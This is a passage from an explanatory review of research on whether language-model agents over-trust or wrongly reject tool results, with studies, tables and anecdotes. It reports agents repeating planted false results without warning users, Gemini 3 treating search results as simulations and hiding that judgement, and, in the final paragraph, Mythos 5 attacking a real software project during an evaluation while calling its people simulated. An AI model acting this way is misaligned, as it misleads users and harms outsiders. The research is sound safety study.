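Telling a model to be more sceptical may only move it down this table. Making it better at telling wrong returns from correct ones would help much more. If a model still flagged 90% of wrong returns but only 0.5% of correct ones, 65% of its alarms would be right.

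A model should question a return when the warning signs are more than X times as likely on a wrong return as on a correct one. The best threshold X is the odds that a return is correct, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a missed error. If 1% of returns are wrong and a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, X is 9.9. If a missed error is a thousand times as harmful, X falls to about 0.1, and the model in the table should question about a quarter of all returns, nearly as many as in the bottom row.

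Academic conferences now screen papers for references that a language model invented. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models as checkers in *HALLMARK*, using a collection of real and false references. They take 2% as a realistic share of false references in submitted papers. At that rate, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent checkers, would be correct. It also missed more than half of the false references. DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged the most references, caught 91% of the false ones but also flagged 70% of the real ones. Each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author, so somebody has to review it by hand.

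Never doubting a tool's returns is no better. If 1% of returns are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 returns is 63%, and agents on long tasks can easily make 100 calls. Errors also spread when each step builds on the last. In Anand and Singh's model, if every step has a chance *g* of introducing a new error and a check catches a share *ρ* of inherited errors, the share of corrupted results settles at *g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*). With *g* at 5% and no checks, almost all results are eventually corrupted. A check that catches only half of inherited errors keeps the share at about 9.5%. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real errors are often partial and may become apparent without a check, but even a mediocre check can clearly help a lot in a long chain.

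### Between accepting and rejecting

When a return looks doubtful, a model has several options. The quickest is a sanity check, which needs no further call. The model checks whether 60 days is a plausible notice period and whether the page concerns this city and rent increases. This would catch a notice period of 600 days but not a stale figure of 30. A sanity check also depends on what the model learned in training, so it is unreliable for recent information. In the HALLMARK tests, GPT-5.1 without tools wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test set, most of them from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025.

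Recomputing is more useful for program output, provided the model uses a different method. For example, counting back the 60 days one at a time would expose the error in the tenant's program, which counted two calendar months instead. For a claim from the web, the equivalent is checking a second, independent source, which here means the ordinance itself rather than another letting agent's blog.

If no good check is available, the model can still answer and pass on its doubt. For example, it might give 60 days and mention that the city's page has no date. It can also tell the tenant that the page gives 60 days but the model would otherwise have expected 30. Reporting the conflict is often the better choice when the user can easily settle the matter, for instance by phoning the housing office. But this takes up the user's time, so the model shouldn't report every trivial disagreement.

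Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would be much worse than none. For an agent, abstaining means not acting. Wang and colleagues compared policies on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, after making some of its stored facts out of date. An agent that ran every available check still took a harmful action in 24% of cases. Their own system, which chose checks by their expected value and could decline to act, took no harmful actions and spent 38% less on checking. But it acted in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the agent that checked everything.

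### When a second call adds nothing

Calling the same tool again is often a worthless check. If the second result would match the first whether or not the first was right, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the model's belief. A calculator will return the same sum, and a repeated search will usually return the same stale page. Repeating a call helps when the fault was temporary, such as a dropped connection, or when the underlying data may have changed.

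Slightly rewording a search is not much better. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, found that 40% of searches for a single item used more than one query, and that the models often changed only a few words between queries. A useful second query would look for a different kind of source or a different fact, such as the date of the council vote that raised the notice period.

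Sub-agents are harder to judge because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Even when its answers agree, they are not independent evidence, because repeating the question may mostly measure how consistent the model is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

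If the errors in *k* reports have a correlation of *ρ*, the reports carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies this formula to an automatic checker that marked eight answers a small model gave to the same prompt. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so its eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

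Asking a different model helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

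A check can also share a hidden fault with the tool it is supposed to test. Anand and Singh give the example of a test that runs on the same system as the program it checks. The test uses few resources and works well until the system develops a fault. As such a fault becomes more likely, the model should switch to an independent check that uses more resources, or to no check at all if the independent one would use too many.

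Even independent sources can mislead a model that combines them badly. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up references, its rate of false alarms more than tripled. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, although every database lacks some real papers. If three databases each independently lack 10% of real papers, this habit would wrongly flag 27% of them, while flagging only papers absent from all three would wrongly flag 0.1%. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a reference only when every database lacks it, and answering "uncertain" or asking a human to review it when only one does.

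### What excessive checking costs

Checking often takes far more time and money than the work being checked. In *Sherlock* (2025), a study of multi-step agent workflows, adding one verifier to one output multiplied the waiting time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests AI fact-checkers on articles written by language models, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, but checking it cost over 20 cents. This difference favours anyone who wants to plant large numbers of false pages.

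Agents already make many calls they don't need. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that call for several tools. In 82.8% of runs, the agent could have dropped or merged at least one call without losing evidence for its answer, and 68% of all calls were unnecessary in this sense. Every result stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again on each later turn. Rechecking a confirmed result belonged to the most common and least harmful kind of unnecessary call. Near-identical repeated calls were more strongly associated with wrong answers, and some agents kept repeating calls until they reached the call limit and could not answer.

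Excessive checking can also make results worse. On AppWorld, another simulated environment, Wang and colleagues found that checking before every action cut harmful actions from 19% to 6% of cases but also cut task success from 35.5% to 11%. The checks let only 55% of the safe actions through, so false alarms probably caused most of the drop in task success. On ToolSandbox, where checking everything let all the safe actions through, task success rose from 68% to 75%. On AppWorld, the selective system did better than constant checking, with 28% success and 8% harmful actions, but it still completed fewer tasks than an agent that never checked.

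Unneeded tool calls can do harm too. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search made models more accurate on questions that had answers but less willing to abstain on questions that had none. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. They asked it for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% corrected a wrong answer, 9.9% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest left the answer no more or less correct. Some of the rest may have helped later, but a small program that predicted which calls were worth making cut the number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question with little change in accuracy.

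Developers can also train a model to call tools more sparingly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, scored models on their accuracy minus a penalty for each question on which they used a tool. Training models to call tools only when their own knowledge was shaky cut tool use by nearly half at similar accuracy. The penalty for a search was 0.4, so a search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for the trivia questions in the experiment but would be reckless for drug doses, and a fixed penalty applies the same threshold to both. Such training can also discourage tool use too much, as when one of the models that Ye and colleagues trained with a conventional reward for efficiency drifted toward making no calls at all.

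### What research on human trust in automation adds

Engineers and psychologists have studied similar problems in people who work with autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call relying too much on a machine "misuse" and neglecting a useful one "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

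Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on is too much trouble. The checking condition also separates trust from reliance, since a model can assign a page an 85% chance of being right and still have good reason not to act on it yet.

Trust in a machine should rise and fall as much as its actual capability does, and it should be specific to particular functions and circumstances. A pilot who trusts an autopilot moderately in every mode, even if that level is right on average, will rely on it too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong. Suspicious people don't necessarily catch more failures. In an experiment Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that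 trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though this explanation is still untested.

False alarms are a common reason people underuse automation. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers who ignored how rare the danger was. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centered Collision-Warning Systems*, make the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the sensor is very good. Drivers dislike false warnings. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe how a "cry-wolf effect" can lead people to ignore automated advice altogether.

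Language models differ from human operators in several ways that limit the comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency in people is largely a matter of attention. A busy operator stops looking at the dial. A model that repeats a false tool output has usually processed every word of it, so reminding it to pay attention may not fix the fault. Operators also learn over months how a machine behaves, while a model without stored memories starts each conversation without knowing how a tool performed in the last one. A pilot can check an instrument by looking out of the window, but a model usually has to check one tool's output with another tool.

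The findings on false alarms apply most directly to people who read a model's answers. If a model warned users every time it flagged a return in the base-rate example, 85% of the warnings would be false, and many users would probably stop reading them before a real one arrived.

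## Do models accept wrong tool results?

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether models doubt their tools. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, sign or order of magnitude. The models tended to copy the result and invent a justification for it, and their accuracy fell up to 47% below their accuracy without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

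Those models are old now, and they never called a tool, because the experimenters pasted the calculator's result into the prompt. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 newer models that could choose when to call a tool, and falsified the tools' results.

### Planting the errors

Yang and colleagues used a web search, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor. Each time, they started with a real tool result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

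The 418 search questions came from FreshQA, a set of factual questions with labels for how quickly each answer changes. Models wrote their own queries, and a second language model rewrote the results on the way back so that they supported a false answer. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer could be of three kinds:

- Plausible: Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.
- Unrelated: "11", the correct answer to a different question in the set.
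- Invented: Teslan Fengrave, who does not exist. For dates and numbers, the invented answer was an absurd value such as the year 54543.

In the sub-agent task, the model had to summarise three named documents from a pool of 45 papers and novels. It received five sentences on each and never saw the documents themselves. In the plausible version, one main claim was false. For instance, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer behind most language models, contained the claim that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. Another version kept every true claim and added a false one.

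The code executor test had 300 one-step calculations, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. Whenever a model ran a program, the test software multiplied every number the program printed by a fixed factor. The results were off by between 1% and a factor of two in the plausible version, and by up to a factor of about 100 in the less plausible version. Half the results also had the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is how often a model gave the planted answer after receiving it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. A language model graded the search answers and summaries. It agreed with human graders on 98.5% of a sample of search answers, and on 94.4% of a sample of summaries on which most human graders agreed with one another.

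### How often models repeated them

These are averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Adoption, other errors | Override, plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 27.3% (added claim) | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% (large error) | 33.5% |

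When search results contradicted something the models knew, they gave up the right answer more than half the time. This override rate is better evidence that models rely on tools too much than the adoption rate is. The adoption rate alone can't show overreliance, since a model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to take it from a search.

Models are more likely to accept a wrong tool result when it is plausible. They seldom accepted an unrelated answer from a search, but they accepted an invented one almost three times as often, presumably because an unfamiliar name can still fit the question.

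No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B repeated only 4.9% of the plausible false results from code but 67.7% of those from search. Gemini-3.7-flash repeated the smallest share from search, 41.1%. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the calculations on their own but gave up 49% to 60% of those correct answers when the executor returned a wrong result.

Models accepted fewer false results when they could easily check them. They accepted 13% of the false results for addition and 57% of those for logarithms. They repeated false claims about 24% of the papers published before their training ended and 55% of those published afterwards.

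Larger models generally did better too, though not on every tool. Yang and colleagues ran 90 of the search questions on four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6). These adopted the plausible falsehood in 49% to 59% of cases and gave up a correct answer in 33% to 40%. The sample is small, and for Sonnet 5 the 95% confidence interval on the override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Stronger models released since may do better, although *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds noise to tool returns, found only a weak link between general reasoning ability and robustness.

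The problem persisted in longer tasks. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that require chaining two to four facts and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. Yang and colleagues also set 54 problems in which a model had to look up a literary fact and then calculate with it. Six models got over 98% of these right when both tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, the models got 26.2% right if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a search did.

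The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from questions about long stories that the model knew only through a sub-agent's report. There are two reasons to discount that figure. Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses, since the questions had four options and a model guessing at random would pass the two-out-of-three test on about 16% of them. A model that hasn't read the story also has little choice but to believe the report.

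### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models also received the false information without calling a tool. They adopted false search results about as often when the tool returned them (75.4%) as when the user claimed to have found them online (77.4%). The same was true of the sub-agent's summaries. But the models adopted 40.2% of the false code results when the executor returned them and only 1.8% when a user supplied the same numbers.

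Some of that gap is reasonable, because a code executor is a better calculator than most people, and some of it comes from the set-up. In the tool runs, the developer's prompt included the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem", and a model that treats this as an order may report the tool's number without accepting it as correct. When the number came from the user, the model had no tool and could do the sum itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much more the models trusted a result because it came from a tool, but it does show that they could do the sums well enough to reject a wrong result almost every time.

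### Noticing an error and passing it on

Yang and colleagues found several signs that models detect wrong tool results. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were false. Six models also left some record of their reasoning. The two Qwen models, which provide their full reasoning, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs in which they went on to give the false answer. They also wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs.

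The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of cases, but they provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. The measure also counts remarks about rounding and formatting, so it can overstate how often models openly doubted the number.

Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted error included a warning to the user. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote most of those warnings, and without it the figure drops to 1.5%. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 27 of the 43 search runs that had a summary of its reasoning, but warned the user in none of them.

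The models' internal activations also differ after true and false results. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of three models just after the first code result came back, using only runs in which the model accepted that result. Given one run with a correct result and one with a false result, the classifier picked out the false one at least 99% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models detected the error, because the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of numbers, such as their size or sign.

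In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faulty tool results during longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Kraishan introduced one fault per task, and a language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the usual format. They also treated 26.8% of successful calls as problems. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when the value is wrong, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

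Agents that treated the faulty result as a problem ended the task in the right state about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% versus 55.7%), but that comparison mixes easy faults with hard ones. Within a single type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, though part of that difference is between models and has little to do with noticing.

Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. In apparent contrast, Yang and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-30B reason before answering cut its adoption of false search results from 81.9% to 63.1%. The two findings may be compatible, because Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent said after the fault. A model that spotted the problem in its private reasoning but did not mention it would count as not having noticed.

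A similar gap appears one step earlier, when a model decides whether to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), most wrong decisions occurred when the model's action didn't match its internal estimate of whether it needed the tool. If the same is true of false tool results, making models more suspicious would address only part of the problem, because many are already suspicious.

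### Is it really overreliance?

"Overreliance" implies that the models should have trusted the code executor less, which isn't obvious. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a sum and the executor is right 99.9% of the time. By the reliability-versus-confidence rule, the model should give the executor's answer, even if it is 99% sure of its own. A real executor is probably more reliable than that. A rational model with nothing else to go on would therefore have an override rate of 100% in this experiment, so by that standard the models trusted the executor too little.

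Experimenters also calculate the override rate in hindsight, using which of the model's unaided answers were correct. The model has at best evidence that it usually gets such questions right.

Trusting search results can be defended in much the same way. The six models in the comparison above answered about 53% of the questions correctly on their own and 94% with genuine search results, so trusting the results worked very well when nobody had tampered with them. The tampering removed the correct answer from the results, so a model that searched again would probably find more support for the false one.

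Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied small Qwen2.5 models that could consult a specialised neural network to classify academic papers. Agreement with the network rose from 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference. But agreeing with a specialised tool is a mistake only if the tool is no better than the model, or if the model could have told which of the tool's answers were wrong.

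Still, the defence doesn't cover everything that Yang and colleagues observed. However reliable a search engine is, a model shouldn't accept "11" as the chancellor of Germany. Models adopted unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases, and in 6.6% of cases where they knew the right answer. Some of those unrelated answers will have been of the right type by chance, such as one person's name in place of another's, so the rate for outright absurdities, which ought to be zero, may be lower.

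Accepting a reversed sign is just as hard to excuse, because a positive number raised to a power can't be negative, and this can be checked without calculation. Models adopted 14.7% of the code results that had a plausible size but the wrong sign. Gemini-3.7-flash adopted none of them, so the task was not too hard, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 44%.

Models also failed to adjust their trust to the type of question. Deferring to a search makes much less sense for a fact that can't have changed than for one that may have, such as this year's champion. On questions the models could answer unaided, the override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change fast. Without search results, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit, when the search results gave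 that answer.

If a model has good reason to trust its executor, a result that contradicts a sum the model has just worked out should be unexpected, which is a reason to check. In this case, a very simple check would have been to print 1 + 1. The software altered every number by the same factor, so the result would not have been 2.

The models' failure to mention the disagreement is the hardest part to defend. A model can reasonably conclude that the executor is right and still tell the user that its own calculation came out differently. The prompt left room for this, since it asked only that the response end with the answer on its own line. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, grades an agent as failing if it meets conflicting evidence and "silently picks one source", and as correct if it reports the conflict.

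So "overreliance" is a fair word for accepting the absurd answers and giving no warning. When a model accepts a logarithm that is off by 5%, the word mostly describes trust in a kind of tool that is usually reliable but was broken in this case.

### What planted errors show about ordinary use

Planting errors shows how often a model repeats a false result it receives, but not how often tools return false results. If one search in 50 returned only a plausible falsehood, an adoption rate of 68% would make about 1.4% of answers wrong. If a code executor misprinted a result once in a million runs, an adoption rate of 35.5% would produce one wrong answer in almost three million. The code results therefore reveal little about everyday calculation, where the more likely problem is a faulty program that runs without errors, as with the tenant's two calendar months. Yang and colleagues did not test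 faulty programs of this kind.

Real searches also tend to return a mixture of true and false pages. *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks that an agent could solve by piecing together scattered records, for example finding which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. It then added a single false document alongside the true records, such as a trade magazine's review naming the wrong supplier. Four strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, switched to the false answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved without that document.

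The agents rarely missed the evidence altogether. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every run, but after the false document appeared it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. When Nie and colleagues gave it all the records along with the false document, it got 91 of 100 tasks right. So it could resolve the conflict but usually stopped looking too soon. The experiment's design favours the falsehood, because only the false document states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one trail of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 switched fell from 84% to 36%.

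Whether a fault lasts also matters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared agents that received good search results, misleading ones or none. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, scored 44.8 with good results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when every result was misleading, so a persistently bad tool was much worse than no tool. But when only the early results were misleading, it scored 39.1. Yang and colleagues falsified every relevant tool result in a run, which is closer to the persistent case, so a passing error in ordinary use should do less harm than the errors in their test.

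Many everyday tool faults leave out information rather than state something false. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on realistic faults in files, databases and web services. When a tool refused access, the agents mostly admitted failure. They gave a wrong answer in 15.3% of those cases, compared with 38.3% when the tool returned part of the data as though it were complete. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had added up half the rows. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

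Some tool results give a model almost no reason to doubt them. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool fetched at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. In 62% of answers based on such results, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro made claims about the total that the results could not support. They never made such claims when the tool gave the full count and stated that the list was incomplete. By Kubsch's standard, which judges a reader on the evidence they had, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the tool's message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a real tool collection called ToolUniverse, likewise warns against always blaming the underlying tool, because a failure can arise anywhere between the agent and the data.

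There is less evidence on errors that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the errors were the agents' own bad decisions or inventions rather than false tool results. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and recover. But it suggests that agents fail to act on contrary evidence even when the errors aren't planted.

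*Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a report that an agent in a deployed system mistook a saved error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

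## Do models reject correct tool results?

The tenant's model might open the ordinance, read that the notice period is 60 days, and still answer 30. This is the reverse of repeating a planted error, and it is harder to spot from outside because the tool worked properly and the model's answer looks like any other wrong answer.

### Mathematics models that overrule their own code

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems by alternating between written reasoning and short Python programs. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for places where the reasoning contradicted a program's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction, and in more than half of the contradictions, the model solving the problem followed its own reasoning instead of the program's output.

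A model can be right to overrule a program, because the model wrote the program and may have made it compute the wrong thing, as the tenant's model did when it counted two calendar months. Xu and colleagues therefore counted separately the cases where the model ignored correct output. These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

In one example, the task was to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The program returned 17, but the model gave 18, the answer it had reached by its own reasoning. Substituting *x* = 4 would have exposed the error. The curve passes through (4, −1), whose squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17, so 18 can't be the minimum.

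The 15% is a share of errors, not of all answers. A model that solves 60% of its problems and ignores a correct output in 15% of its errors gets 6% of all problems wrong this way. Looking only at wrong solutions also overstates how often models favor their own reasoning, because a model that drops bad reasoning for a correct output gets the problem right and isn't counted. Suppose a model's reasoning conflicts with a tool's output 100 times, and the output is right 70 times, the reasoning 20 times and neither 10 times. If the model follows the output 80% of the time whichever is right, it makes 40 errors, and in 16 of them it followed its own reasoning. Its errors alone would suggest that it rejects the output 40% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

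So these models may not generally prefer their own reasoning to their code. But they lost correct answers that their code had already produced, and at least some of these errors were avoidable. Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points with a method that tells the model when to accept an output.

### Answers that don't depend on the data

A model can also ignore its tools and still answer correctly, which an ordinary test won't detect. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, looked for this in agents that analyse biological data. The agents received a question, possible answers and files recording gene activity in individual cells, then wrote and ran code to find the answer.

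For each of 18 questions, Zhang and Li ran the same agent on the original files and on three edited versions. One edit left the evidence intact and only shuffled and renamed things. Another removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. The third reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, so that the data supported a different option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

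Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet all of these conditions:

- The agent answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is gone, it changes its answer or reports that the data don't support one.
- When the evidence points to another option, it gives that option.

A single run cannot show whether an agent's answer depends on a tool's result. Two agents could run the same code, print the same numbers and give the same answer, even if one relied on the numbers and the other would have given the same answer without them. The only way to tell them apart is to change the numbers and see whether each agent's answer changes.

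| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data, 83% without any data, and 41% on the evidence-grounded measure. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the files. The agent noticed that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

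That agent had a point, since ruling out the other options is legitimate in a multiple-choice test. In about one in five correct runs, the agent kept its answer when the evidence was withdrawn but followed the evidence when it was reversed, which is consistent with ruling out options. The 41% therefore understates how often the agents used the data. Their failure to mention the missing evidence is harder to excuse. The Claude agents reported that the question couldn't be answered from the data in only 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. Haiku's lead in the table is also smaller than it looks, because it comes partly from changing answers without mentioning that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the score that requires an explicit statement, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

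Reversing the evidence in the data file is a better test of whether agents reject correct results, because the code then accurately reports data that support a different answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Their job was to analyse the supplied data, yet most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A scientist could reasonably doubt a file that contradicted a textbook fact in biology, since a mislabelled file is far more likely than a mistake in thousands of papers, but would mention that doubt. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed them only 67% of the time.

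Zhang and Li tested whether the agents couldn't do the analysis or were letting their parametric knowledge override it. They took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name, in the question and the files, with a meaningless identifier, so that the agents couldn't use what they knew about genes such as PECAM1. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

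The most natural explanation is that the models had often relied on recall over the data. Zhang and Li add that hiding the names also removes other cues in the wording, so recall may not account for the whole difference. They also ran the Claude agents on four synthetic genetics problems where recall could help little. Opus 5.5 solved 42%, Sonnet 5 solved 17% and Haiku 4.5 solved none, and the main obstacle was weak analysis.

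### The model that wouldn't believe it was 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting good evidence involves Google's Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, it labelled them fabrications and listed supposed signs of AI generation.

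Karpathy then realised that the search tool was off. With search on, the model looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised for having doubted the evidence. It had rejected evidence from a user but accepted what the search tool returned. The set-up may also have been unusual. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes a post in which Karpathy suspected that this was an earlier version of the model with "a stale system prompt", meaning that the standing instructions that precede a conversation were out of date.

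Some doubt was reasonable, because a user can fake a screenshot and the language model had no way to check. But it seems to have started with the unreasonable belief that almost no time could have passed since training. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reader who starts with a belief that strong treats each true report mainly as evidence against its source. Karpathy's articles had much the same effect on the language model.

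### Search results treated as simulations

Gemini 3 did doubt genuine tool results on other occasions. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes asking it in February 2026 who leads the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but its reasoning described search results dated 2026 as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". When jefftk asked about a recent podcast episode, its reasoning described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and took this as a sign that somebody was testing it.

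Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes a similar experience in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. She asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events. The model decided in its reasoning that the piece was fiction set in 2025, then returned the edits without mentioning this. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports her observation that the model would search the web to find out whether it was in a simulation and, after reading the results, often became more convinced that it was. Another user reported that Gemini doubted the date, and sometimes the search results, in a substantial fraction of their coding sessions.

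These are anecdotes, and none of these people counted how often it happened. The behavior is also milder than it first sounds, because by jefftk's account the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end and mainly wasted time building elaborate hypotheticals. In an experiment that checked only final answers, the model would appear to have trusted its search results. Such disbelief is harmless when the task is to name a cabinet secretary, but a model that treats everything around it as unreal may also take less care about the consequences of its actions.

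The UK AI Security Institute investigated one such case. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test, while stating that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's grounds for that belief. For instance, the model saw that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds directions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and supports neither conclusion.

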